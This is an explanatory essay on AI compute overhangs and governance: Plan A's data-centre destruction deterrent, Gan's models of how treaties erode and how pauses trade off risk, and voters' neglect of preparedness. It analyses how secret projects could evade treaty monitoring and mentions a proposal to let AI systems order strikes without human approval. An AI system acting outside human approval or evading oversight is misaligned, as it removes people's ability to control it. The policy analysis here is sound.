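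Plan A also deliberately creates an overhang by calling for far more compute. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, defends this in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. He argues that inspectors can count and guard chips, whereas a better algorithm can leak to a secret project. Extra chips also let developers choose safer methods that are less efficient. But he admits that if the deal collapsed, states would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

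The plan would keep rivals from racing through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from the other. If the deal failed, neither country could defend its data centres, so each would destroy them as it left. Both would keep a smaller stock of hardware in "cold storage", proportional to what they had before the deal, and would restart roughly from there.

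### Would governments carry out the destruction?

Davidson's objection, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the extra compute makes the deal less stable. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

5² = 25 times as fast in 2033

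5⁴ = 625 times as fast in 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. A government that feared its rival might try to start one would be tempted to go first.

A reader of the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some experiments take a week to give a result, however many chips a researcher has. Shulman and Sandberg described this serial bottleneck in 2010. It makes an intelligence explosion that takes only a day hard to believe, and even two weeks may be too short. Yet even an explosion that took three months would leave two governments little time to detect it, agree on what was happening and act.

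Davidson worries more that nobody would order the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Likewise, China might spare American data centres because it did not want to lose its own. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing with all its chips and destroying a large part of both economies, including the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace the lost data centres. Destruction would also put China further behind, because in the scenario the United States has less than twice China's compute by 2040 but ten times as much in cold storage.

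The authors anticipated this problem and chose sites where the data centres would be as easy as possible to destroy. They argue that if the data centres were further from the opposing country, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, or not bother to destroy them. The choice of sites explains how a government could carry out the threat, but it does much less to explain why a president who doubted that AI was dangerous would do so. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems make the decision, which would mean trusting AI to bomb data centres without human approval.

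It is also unclear what would justify the destruction. A critic points out in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders bargain and threaten until they agree to ban a new method. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure. The critic also doubts that China, which leads in many industries and is only months behind in AI, would think it needed such an invasive deal. The author conceded that China would have less reason to join if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more.

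Other critics worry about the power that monitoring would give to governments. Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, compares the plan to central planning and thinks it underestimates the danger from the state. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see too. But the public would see how developers train AI, while inspectors might be able to read what people write to it, so privacy would depend on rules that a government could later drop.

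Verification also requires more trust than the plan's supporters suggest. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman lists what each side would have to accept from the other, including the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. By the project's own assessment, much of the core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or has not started.

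The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. One estimates that such a deal would have about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, and another puts the risk that a secret project overtakes it at around 20%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who doubts the plan would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop AI development altogether.

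### An agreement becomes harder to keep as compute grows

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the growth of compute affects a deal in which a leading country and a follower both pause AI development but keep doing safety research. Gan focuses on the *response window*, the time a state has to act after a rival starts to break the agreement and before the rival's gain is decisive, whereas earlier models of AI races mostly concern how much risk the racers take.

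The follower begins six months behind. If it secretly carries on while the leader stands still, it advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. The second source shrinks as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months. If the speeds stay constant, the time needed is

ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and a is the speed of its own research. A follower that at first gets 80% of its progress from the leader needs about 12 months to close a six-month gap. In Gan's full model the share is 81%, research speeds up over time, and the answer is again 12 months.

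But compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research speed. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, although the follower still looks six months behind.

Gan then asks when cheating pays. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

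1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 0.32. With monitoring that would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. To reach 0.32, m × w has to be about 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 per month. The shortest window at which the agreement still works is

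0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Rate of detection needed, per month | Worth the cost to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, but the time needed to catch up falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, though the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's benefits to them.

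Deterring a secret project is also much easier than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% at the start of the pause would require a detection rate of about 0.19 per month (ln 10 ÷ 12), well over three times what either country would pay for. A government that cheated for reasons outside the model, such as misjudging the odds, would probably succeed.

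### What would make it last longer?

Gan varies the assumptions to see which matter most.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
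| Equal rivals; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals; a 6-month lead is decisive | Never works |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest benefit, because the countries can then afford to watch more closely as the window shrinks. Shared safety research also helps, by lowering the risk of catastrophe while both countries comply. In Gan's example, an agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety work cuts that risk from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and justifies more spending on monitoring. The shortest workable window then falls to 5.44 months.

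Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it relies on its own research. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and an agreement can begin only if monitoring is cheaper than in the main example. If the rivals are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The agreement then works only if a cheater needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage.

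This is awkward for Plan A, which would bring China closer to the United States in compute and publish everyone's methods. *Racing to the Precipice* gives another reason for concern, because in its model a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken. Equality may make a deal fairer and easier to sign, but it also makes the deal's collapse more dangerous.

Gan's dates rest on a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and on payoffs and a cost of monitoring that Gan chose as illustrations, so they are not forecasts. The main example also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, even though the leader in the model can restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. If the model used the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused,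 so its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The window shrinks under all these assumptions as long as compute grows. It would shrink more slowly if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as installed compute did in the latest year, rather than Gan's fourfold. For equal rivals and a decisive lead of 12 months, Gan's formula would then give almost 17 months instead of 12.4. If governments also slowed chip production until compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would give about 35 months, provided the pause was long enough. Slowing hardware growth could therefore help an agreement as much as making inspections much cheaper.

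### If the breakthrough needs few chips

The secret project that Gan analyzes uses methods its rival already understands. A project with a new method would move faster. If a breakthrough made research ten times as fast for the follower with as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time would fall from 4.4 months to about 15 days under Gan's formula. To deter that follower, the leader would need a detection rate of roughly 0.77 per month, about 14 times the most that either country would pay for.

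Such a project might have to use chips in monitored data centres, unless its method needed so few that it could run on hidden ones. By the same rough estimates of the brain's computing capacity as before, the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored could match between a third of a brain and 320 brains. The 225,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A might fail to find could match 4,500 to 4.5 million brains. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That may be right for methods that depend on scale, but not for one that needs few chips.

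Alexander accepts this limit. He writes that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, states that do not trust each other can no longer make a reliable deal, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. This is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two. A reader of Davidson's article thinks that today's language models learn new skills too slowly to cause an intelligence explosion, but that revenue from them pays for hardware that some later method could use to cause one. Shulman and Sandberg described this danger, and rules written for language models might not cover it.

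To keep rivals from racing after a breakthrough, governments would have to control knowledge as well as chips. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from finding and publishing a much more efficient algorithm. The reader wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearance, with China and the United States stationing officials in each other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors saw some benefit in this but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked how the deal could survive once both governments knew the algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The reader admitted that secrecy would mainly provide more time.

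Plan A's openness is a weakness here. One of its authors estimates that if developers published their methods, secret projects could use about 38% of all progress in AI capabilities, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. The plan allows governments to ban a dangerous method after its discovery, but by then the method would already be public. Another participant in the discussion considered this a minor risk, because about 90% of past progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of compute. However, the breakthrough might belong to the other 10%.

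MIRI's treaty suits a late breakthrough better because it restricts research before anyone has found the method. But like the compute caps that Barnett studied, it would do more to prevent developers from scaling up a method than from discovering it. The treaty would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and eight are enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

An agreement's effectiveness therefore depends on how many chips the method needs. Inspectors have a good chance of detecting an attempt that needs hundreds of thousands. If a few hundred are enough, they could miss one project but still prevent most chip owners from joining a race. The inspections have to be in place before the breakthrough, because preparing the monitoring equipment for Plan A would by itself take one or two years.

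## Is it safer to advance software sooner, or to pause?

Norms, limits on chips and treaties are meant to soften the effects of a late breakthrough if one comes. An alternative strategy is to prevent a surplus of compute from forming. If AI software advances quickly enough, the best systems will always need most of the available compute, and each further improvement will require more chips.

### Ending the stall early

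In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave two versions of this strategy. The direct one is to remove the limits on software now. He presumed this would be very hard, because otherwise somebody would already have done it. Extra money and staff would also be of limited help if research faces the serial bottleneck he described.

An indirect way to advance software sooner is to reach brain emulation before AI. Sandberg expected emulation to depend mainly on hardware, and thought people could speed it up immediately by working harder on scanning technology and the relevant neuroscience. The first emulations would then arrive while hardware was still scarce, so their numbers would grow gradually.

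Sandberg worried that the neuroscience might get stuck instead. Hardware would accumulate while researchers struggled to turn brain scans into working minds, and a late success would cause the same kind of jump. Emulations might also supply the ideas that AI researchers lack. He thought this would be relatively good news, because AI would then arrive early, while hardware still limited it.

Bostrom was less pleased by that prospect because, according to *Superintelligence 27*, he feared that work on emulation would lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's workings without copying a whole mind. Sandberg worried mainly about spare hardware, while Bostrom also worried about developers who do not understand what they have built.

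Bostrom found a weakness in each supposed advantage of emulations. They might be easier to understand than AI because people know how human minds perform, but people don't know how modified minds would behave, and engineers might design an AI to be easier to understand. Emulations might inherit human values, but perhaps only if the copies were more exact than useful work requires, and people are often not very nice. The takeoff might be slower, because emulations could need more hardware than an efficient AI or be faster than people without being much cleverer. But a slower takeoff would make competition among several powers more likely.

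AI might still follow emulation, which would mean a second dangerous transition. Bostrom expected the second transition to be less explosive because the world would already contain many fast digital minds. Those minds would be closer to the AI in ability and might control it more easily. He concluded that emulation probably makes the first transition safer, but that the total risk of two transitions is unclear.

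He thought the case for promoting brain emulation was better if emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway. That no longer looks likely, because AI already writes most of the code at a leading laboratory and nobody has emulated a human brain. Emulation could probably overtake AI only if AI progress stalled for a very long time.

### Altman's argument of 2023

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. An early AGI seemed easier to coordinate around and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe. Altman added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

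Advancing software sooner works only if software gains on hardware. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that Altman was weakening his own case by trying to greatly increase chip production. Suppose a push for faster AI ends a stall in progress after three years instead of five. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have grown 16-fold by the breakthrough instead of 98-fold. But if the same push raises the growth of compute to fourfold a year, it will have grown 64-fold, which removes most of the benefit.

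An earlier start may not leave more time before superintelligence, because more chips could bring forward both the start of the takeoff and its end. A participant in a forum thread on the article pointed out that people who expect more time are treating the date of superintelligence as fixed.

In September 2026 Altman, the most prominent advocate of the argument for advancing software sooner, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His change of position does not show that the argument was wrong in 2023.

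### Would racing ahead prevent a jump?

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answers the overhang argument for racing ahead in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* It calls the strategy suicidal because people are too far from solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, and nobody can yet train one that robustly cares about what its developers want. Training more of them sooner does not solve that problem. The supplement also cites Soares's view that alignment requires steps that must be done one after another, so a faster race leaves less time for them.

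Advancing software sooner might not prevent a jump. An AI that needs a large share of the world's compute could still discover better algorithms and chip designs, which might soon make it possible to run a thousand faster successors. There seems to be plenty of room to improve efficiency, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb. Once developers finish training a large model, they can also use the training chips to run many copies of it.

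These points are strong because a surplus can appear without any stall. A method that did the same work with a hundredth of the compute would give chip owners about as much extra capacity as five years of 2.5-fold annual growth, even if every chip had been busy beforehand. But the same method could also arrive after a delay, when there are more chips, so the argument does not by itself favour waiting. Waiting helps if safety researchers can use the extra years well, and Altman's remark about capable models suggests that some of their work needs stronger AI.

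### Would a pause create one?

Supporters of a pause reply that it would also weaken demand for chips, so fewer would accumulate. The size of this effect depends on what the pause covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a temporary pause in which a laboratory uses all its compute to serve customers. Such a pause might barely reduce orders for chips.

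A pause on large training runs could also leave researchers free to improve algorithms. Suppose that for three years compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and better methods kept cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated:

(2.5 × 6)³ ≈ 3,400

After the pause, developers could train as if they had up to 3,400 times as much compute. The actual figure would be lower because researchers need large runs to test and exploit many methods. Still, a narrow pause could create a much larger surplus than a software stall of the same length, in which only the hardware improves.

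### Adding up the danger

A pause may remove more danger than a hardware surplus adds, so a surplus is not necessarily a reason to avoid pausing. Gan offers a model for comparing the two. It covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

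A *hazard* is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The *cumulative hazard* is the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe in that year is slightly lower, about 11%, because the catastrophe can happen only once. In general, a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a probability of 75%.

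In Gan's model the hazard in any month is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from holding a system of a given capability, which lasts as long as the system exists. k is the danger from advancing to a stronger system, per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of the advance. S is safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months. The total danger from advancing stays the same, but the danger from holding systems lasts longer. In this model, a slowdown therefore raises the risk unless researchers use the extra time to learn something.

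Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers have given far lower medians of 5 to 10%, so Gan's figures are best read as an illustration of how the dangers trade off.

Suppose a laboratory stops for 12 months at the start and its safety research yields nothing. The first system is fairly safe to hold, with a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 of cumulative hazard. Meanwhile compute doubles every six months and reaches four times its earlier level. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the laboratory resumes at twice its original speed. It finishes in about 11 months instead of 18 and spends less time holding the dangerous later systems, which saves 0.201:

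0.0282 − 0.201 ≈ −0.173

The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything. The entire reduction comes from catch-up growth, which opponents of a pause fear.

Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the risk, because a laboratory that stops later has a more dangerous system while it waits. Going slowly throughout is also worse than stopping early. If a rule cut capability research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and safety research still yielded nothing, the probability of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

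### When haste adds danger of its own

The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that the monthly danger from advancing is proportional to speed. Under that assumption, a laboratory that moves twice as fast faces twice the danger per month for half as many months, so the total danger does not change.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the danger at any moment as proportional to the speed of advance raised to the power ζ (zeta). Making the same advances r times as fast then multiplies the total danger from advancing by r^(ζ − 1), so going faster reduces the total if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

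Putting different values of ζ into Gan's scenario, with the same danger at full speed, gives these results for a 12-month pause at the start that produces no safety knowledge:

| ζ | Effect of doubling speed on the monthly danger from advancing | Effect on the total danger from advancing | Probability of catastrophe with the pause (75% without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 67% |
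| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged | 70% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times | 78% |
| 3 | 8 times | 4 times | 85% |

The pause starts to do harm when ζ passes about 1.6, the value at which doubling the speed roughly triples the monthly danger. Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could be below 1 if one safeguard covers many experiments at once, as wastewater monitoring can give early warning of an outbreak from any of several laboratories. It could be well above 1 if people need time to find the faults in each advance before the next advance arrives. The argument that a hardware overhang is dangerous depends on the second possibility, which seems more plausible for a jump that takes weeks than for one that takes a year.

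Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a general reason to keep advancing technology. If existing technology is dangerous and the danger never falls to zero, stopping progress forever makes a catastrophe certain eventually. Progress can bring safer technology, and a richer society is willing to spend more on safety. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

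That conclusion is weaker support for racing than it may seem. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, presents the paper as a case against slowing down. But it also quotes a passage saying that faster growth increases the danger from advancing if that danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, there is a limit to how fast it is safe to advance.

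Skipping years of ordinary background danger can also bring little benefit. In one example from the 2024 version, that danger is about 0.1% a year, and leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival, which is about 65%, by only 0.7 percentage points. A pause that made AI even slightly safer could raise that chance by more.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also concerns progress in all technologies together. They give a counterexample in which acceleration speeds up a dangerous technology but doesn't make safety measures improve any faster, which can reduce the chance of survival to zero. AI could resemble this case if alignment takes a fixed number of years however good the models are.

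### Learning during a pause

Gan's figures for a pause improve greatly when safety research works. If the laboratory stops capability research for a year at the start, moves that compute to safety research, and then follows its original path at the original pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure was chosen to fit the AI Futures Project's guess about the effect of regulation, and the true rate is unknown.

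A laboratory can also deal with the overhang by returning at its original pace. After a year it has four times as much compute, so it needs only an eighth of it for the capability research that used to take half. The rest can go to safety research or customers. A rule capping the share of compute that laboratories use for capability research could prevent catch-up growth without removing any chips. Inspectors might struggle to enforce it, because capability research can be hard to tell from safety research.

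Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. In the scenario the ceiling is 0.0492, but without safety knowledge the last system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from existing, about 57 times as much. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At the assumed rate of progress each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, a laboratory can meet both by spending the first year on safety alone, then repeating its original path with all spare compute in safety research, though customers would get nothing until month 30.

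### Should the pause come late?

In the main scenario, safety research is equally productive throughout, which favours pausing early. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to become much more productive once developers have an undeployed AGI. Researchers could then test the real system in confinement and use it in safety work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

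Gan tested a milder version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2, which gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and a late pause is a bigger gamble because the laboratory has a more dangerous system if the expected burst of learning does not come.

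Bostrom's preference for speed also depends on whose interests count. He considers only people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left and might live 1,400 with the medicine that superintelligence could develop. On those figures an immediate launch would lengthen their expected lives even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone. When waiting makes AI safer, his simplest model puts the best delay, in years, at

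ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile. At 10% a year the best delay is about nine years, at 50% about four and at 90% less than two.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy. In a forum note on the paper, he explains that he left the aim of minimising existential risk for future work. As he argued in 2003, someone who gives full weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety.

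He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends, before the world has had any practice living with weaker AI. In the extreme case, a pause could last until consumer computers can run a dangerous system, and nobody could then control its spread. He thinks the least risky pause is one where a leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But current leads are only a few months, which leaves little room for this.

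### When does each strategy make sense?

Advancing software early is most attractive when chips are still scarce and their numbers will grow regardless. The case for it is stronger if a sudden advance is much more dangerous than a gradual one, and if safety researchers learn mainly by studying capable systems. But for methods that need little compute, the opportunity has largely passed, because enough chips are already installed to scale them up widely.

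A pause makes more sense when existing systems are fairly safe to hold and researchers can learn things that will still apply to stronger ones. It also requires that rivals don't advance in secret and that there is some limit on chips, algorithm research, or how quickly developers scale up afterwards. Without such a limit, an early pause is justified only if ζ is low or safety research is productive enough to outweigh the jump.

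When software progress stalls because a key idea is missing, nobody can advance it on demand. Pausing frontier development before the breakthrough also gives safety researchers little to study if the breakthrough will be a different kind of AI. A short pause after the discovery looks more useful. Developers could test the new method on a small number of chips and then scale it up in stages, with most of the surplus hardware still off limits, but they would have to agree to this in advance.

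## Why are protections hard to keep up when the threat seems unlikely?

A plan to pause after a breakthrough is useful only if the agreement, the inspectors and the legal powers behind it still exist when the breakthrough comes. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg doubted they would last, because few groups would expect the breakthrough and the incentives to pay for protection against it would be weak.

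The end of a stall in AI progress is almost by definition a surprise, because if most researchers could see which idea was missing, they would be working on it and progress would soon resume. Sandberg's advice was for a world in which AI makes little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, because that pattern would suggest that software is the limit and that surplus hardware is building up. Most people would instead take the same pattern as a sign that AI had been oversold. As the stall continues, the possible jump gets larger, but warnings about it become harder to believe.

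The incentive problem would remain even if everyone accepted the danger. Protection costs money every year, while its benefit comes in a single year that nobody can predict. Everyone then benefits, including countries and companies that paid nothing, so each would rather let others pay. If a government limits its chip industry for 15 years and no breakthrough comes, voters may conclude that it wasted 15 years of growth.

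### How a plateau changes the politics

Leicht (2024) gives a fuller account of the politics in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, an essay on the website Tech Policy Press. AI progress might level off because investors lose patience before products earn enough, or because current methods prove unsuited to important tasks. In either case, Leicht expects the plateau to be temporary, since growing compute and better algorithms would eventually make AI attractive to investors again.

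Until then, with few striking advances or new harms in the news, politicians become less willing to regulate. Companies press them to cut existing rules so that innovation can end the plateau. People also treat the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false. Leicht compares this to the boy who cried wolf, because policymakers come to distrust both the policies and the people who proposed them, even when those people later propose something new.

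Meanwhile compute keeps getting cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train in the field, because these trends depend on many industries besides AI. Leicht asks readers to imagine the language models of 2024 first appearing when a dollar bought 100 times as much compute. Developers would have scaled them up much faster, and governments would have had much less time to respond. Barnett cites an estimate that computing power per dollar grows 30% a year, and at that rate a hundredfold improvement takes about 18 years.

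Leicht adds a kind of overhang that Sandberg did not discuss. The faults of early chatbots did little damage because few people depended on them. After a plateau, businesses would already have AI built into their software and the public would be used to it, so a new kind of AI could spread before anyone had found its weaknesses. Those weaknesses might also be unfamiliar, and safety methods developed for language models may not work on a different design. Even a country that kept all its safety experts through the plateau might then lack the expertise it needed.

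### How much should quiet years reassure anyone?

Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a breakthrough has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of 20 years without one is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Twenty quiet years would therefore happen two times in three even though the danger was real throughout. Now take someone who began 50% confident in this danger and 50% confident that there was none. After 20 quiet years, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a confidence of

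(0.5 × 0.67) ÷ (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.40

This person's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in the next year falls only from 1% to 0.8%. But if the hardware at stake doubled every two years, there is now about 1,000 times as much. Even if spending did not increase and only computing power per dollar grew, at 1.3-fold a year, there is 190 times as much. The lower chance would justify reducing the protections by a fifth at most, and the larger stakes are a reason to strengthen them.

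The result depends heavily on how soon someone expected the breakthrough.

| Yearly chance of a breakthrough, if the danger is real | Chance of 20 quiet years | Confidence in the danger afterwards (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

If 20 years pass without a breakthrough, people who said one was probably only a few years away deserve to lose most of their credibility. The reaction Leicht fears is therefore partly rational. But the public would be wrong to judge someone who put the chance at 2% just as harshly, and that mistake is easy to make because urgent warnings get more attention than modest ones.

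Even an official who gets the probabilities right has little reason to act on them. At 50% confidence, the chance of a breakthrough during a four-year term is about 4%. An official who scraps the protections saves money immediately and has about a 96% chance of leaving office before anyone needs them.

### Voters and rare disasters

Researchers can use natural disasters to measure this incentive, because governments can spend money before or after the damage. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in U.S. counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings. Relief spending included payments to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake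 planning.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. Their standard error implies a wide range for the single cycle, roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. Further spending would achieve less per dollar if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects.

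Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent five cents, or one cent excluding firefighting grants, which had grown sharply after the attacks of September 11.

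Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters did not reward spending more in the last year before an election, as they would have if they had short memories. They also did not reward projects that began and ended within one term, as they would have if they were only unsure which president deserved the credit. The size of the projects made no difference. The best clue was that relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals. Almost all preparedness spending buys something that people share, such as a flood barrier. Protection against a sudden AI jump would be shared even more widely, and if it worked, nobody would see what it had prevented.

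A disaster can change people's priorities, but often only briefly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real decline was probably smaller. Earlier, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978, but it moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

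Personal experience may not be essential, though. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which voters opposed such spending mainly because they were uninformed or mistaken about its advantages over relief, not because they had never lived through a disaster. This is encouraging for AI, since nobody can experience a breakthrough before it happens. But nobody can show voters how much damage an AI treaty would prevent, as an engineer can for a levee.

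### A stockpile that lapsed and a search that lasted

Pandemics come often enough that governments should find them easier to prepare for than a late AI breakthrough. There have been five since 1918, or about one every 20 years. In 2006, when bird flu was in the news, California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and a stockpile that included 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 ventilators. The state stopped paying for their upkeep during a budget crisis in 2011, nine years before Covid-19 arrived. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of what the equipment had cost.

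The federal government made similar choices. It handed out tens of millions of masks from its own stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. After the Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, the White House set up an office for pandemic threats, but in 2018 it folded the office into other teams. Even after Covid-19 struck, Congress did not approve the $88 billion over five years that the White House requested in 2022 to prepare for future pandemics.

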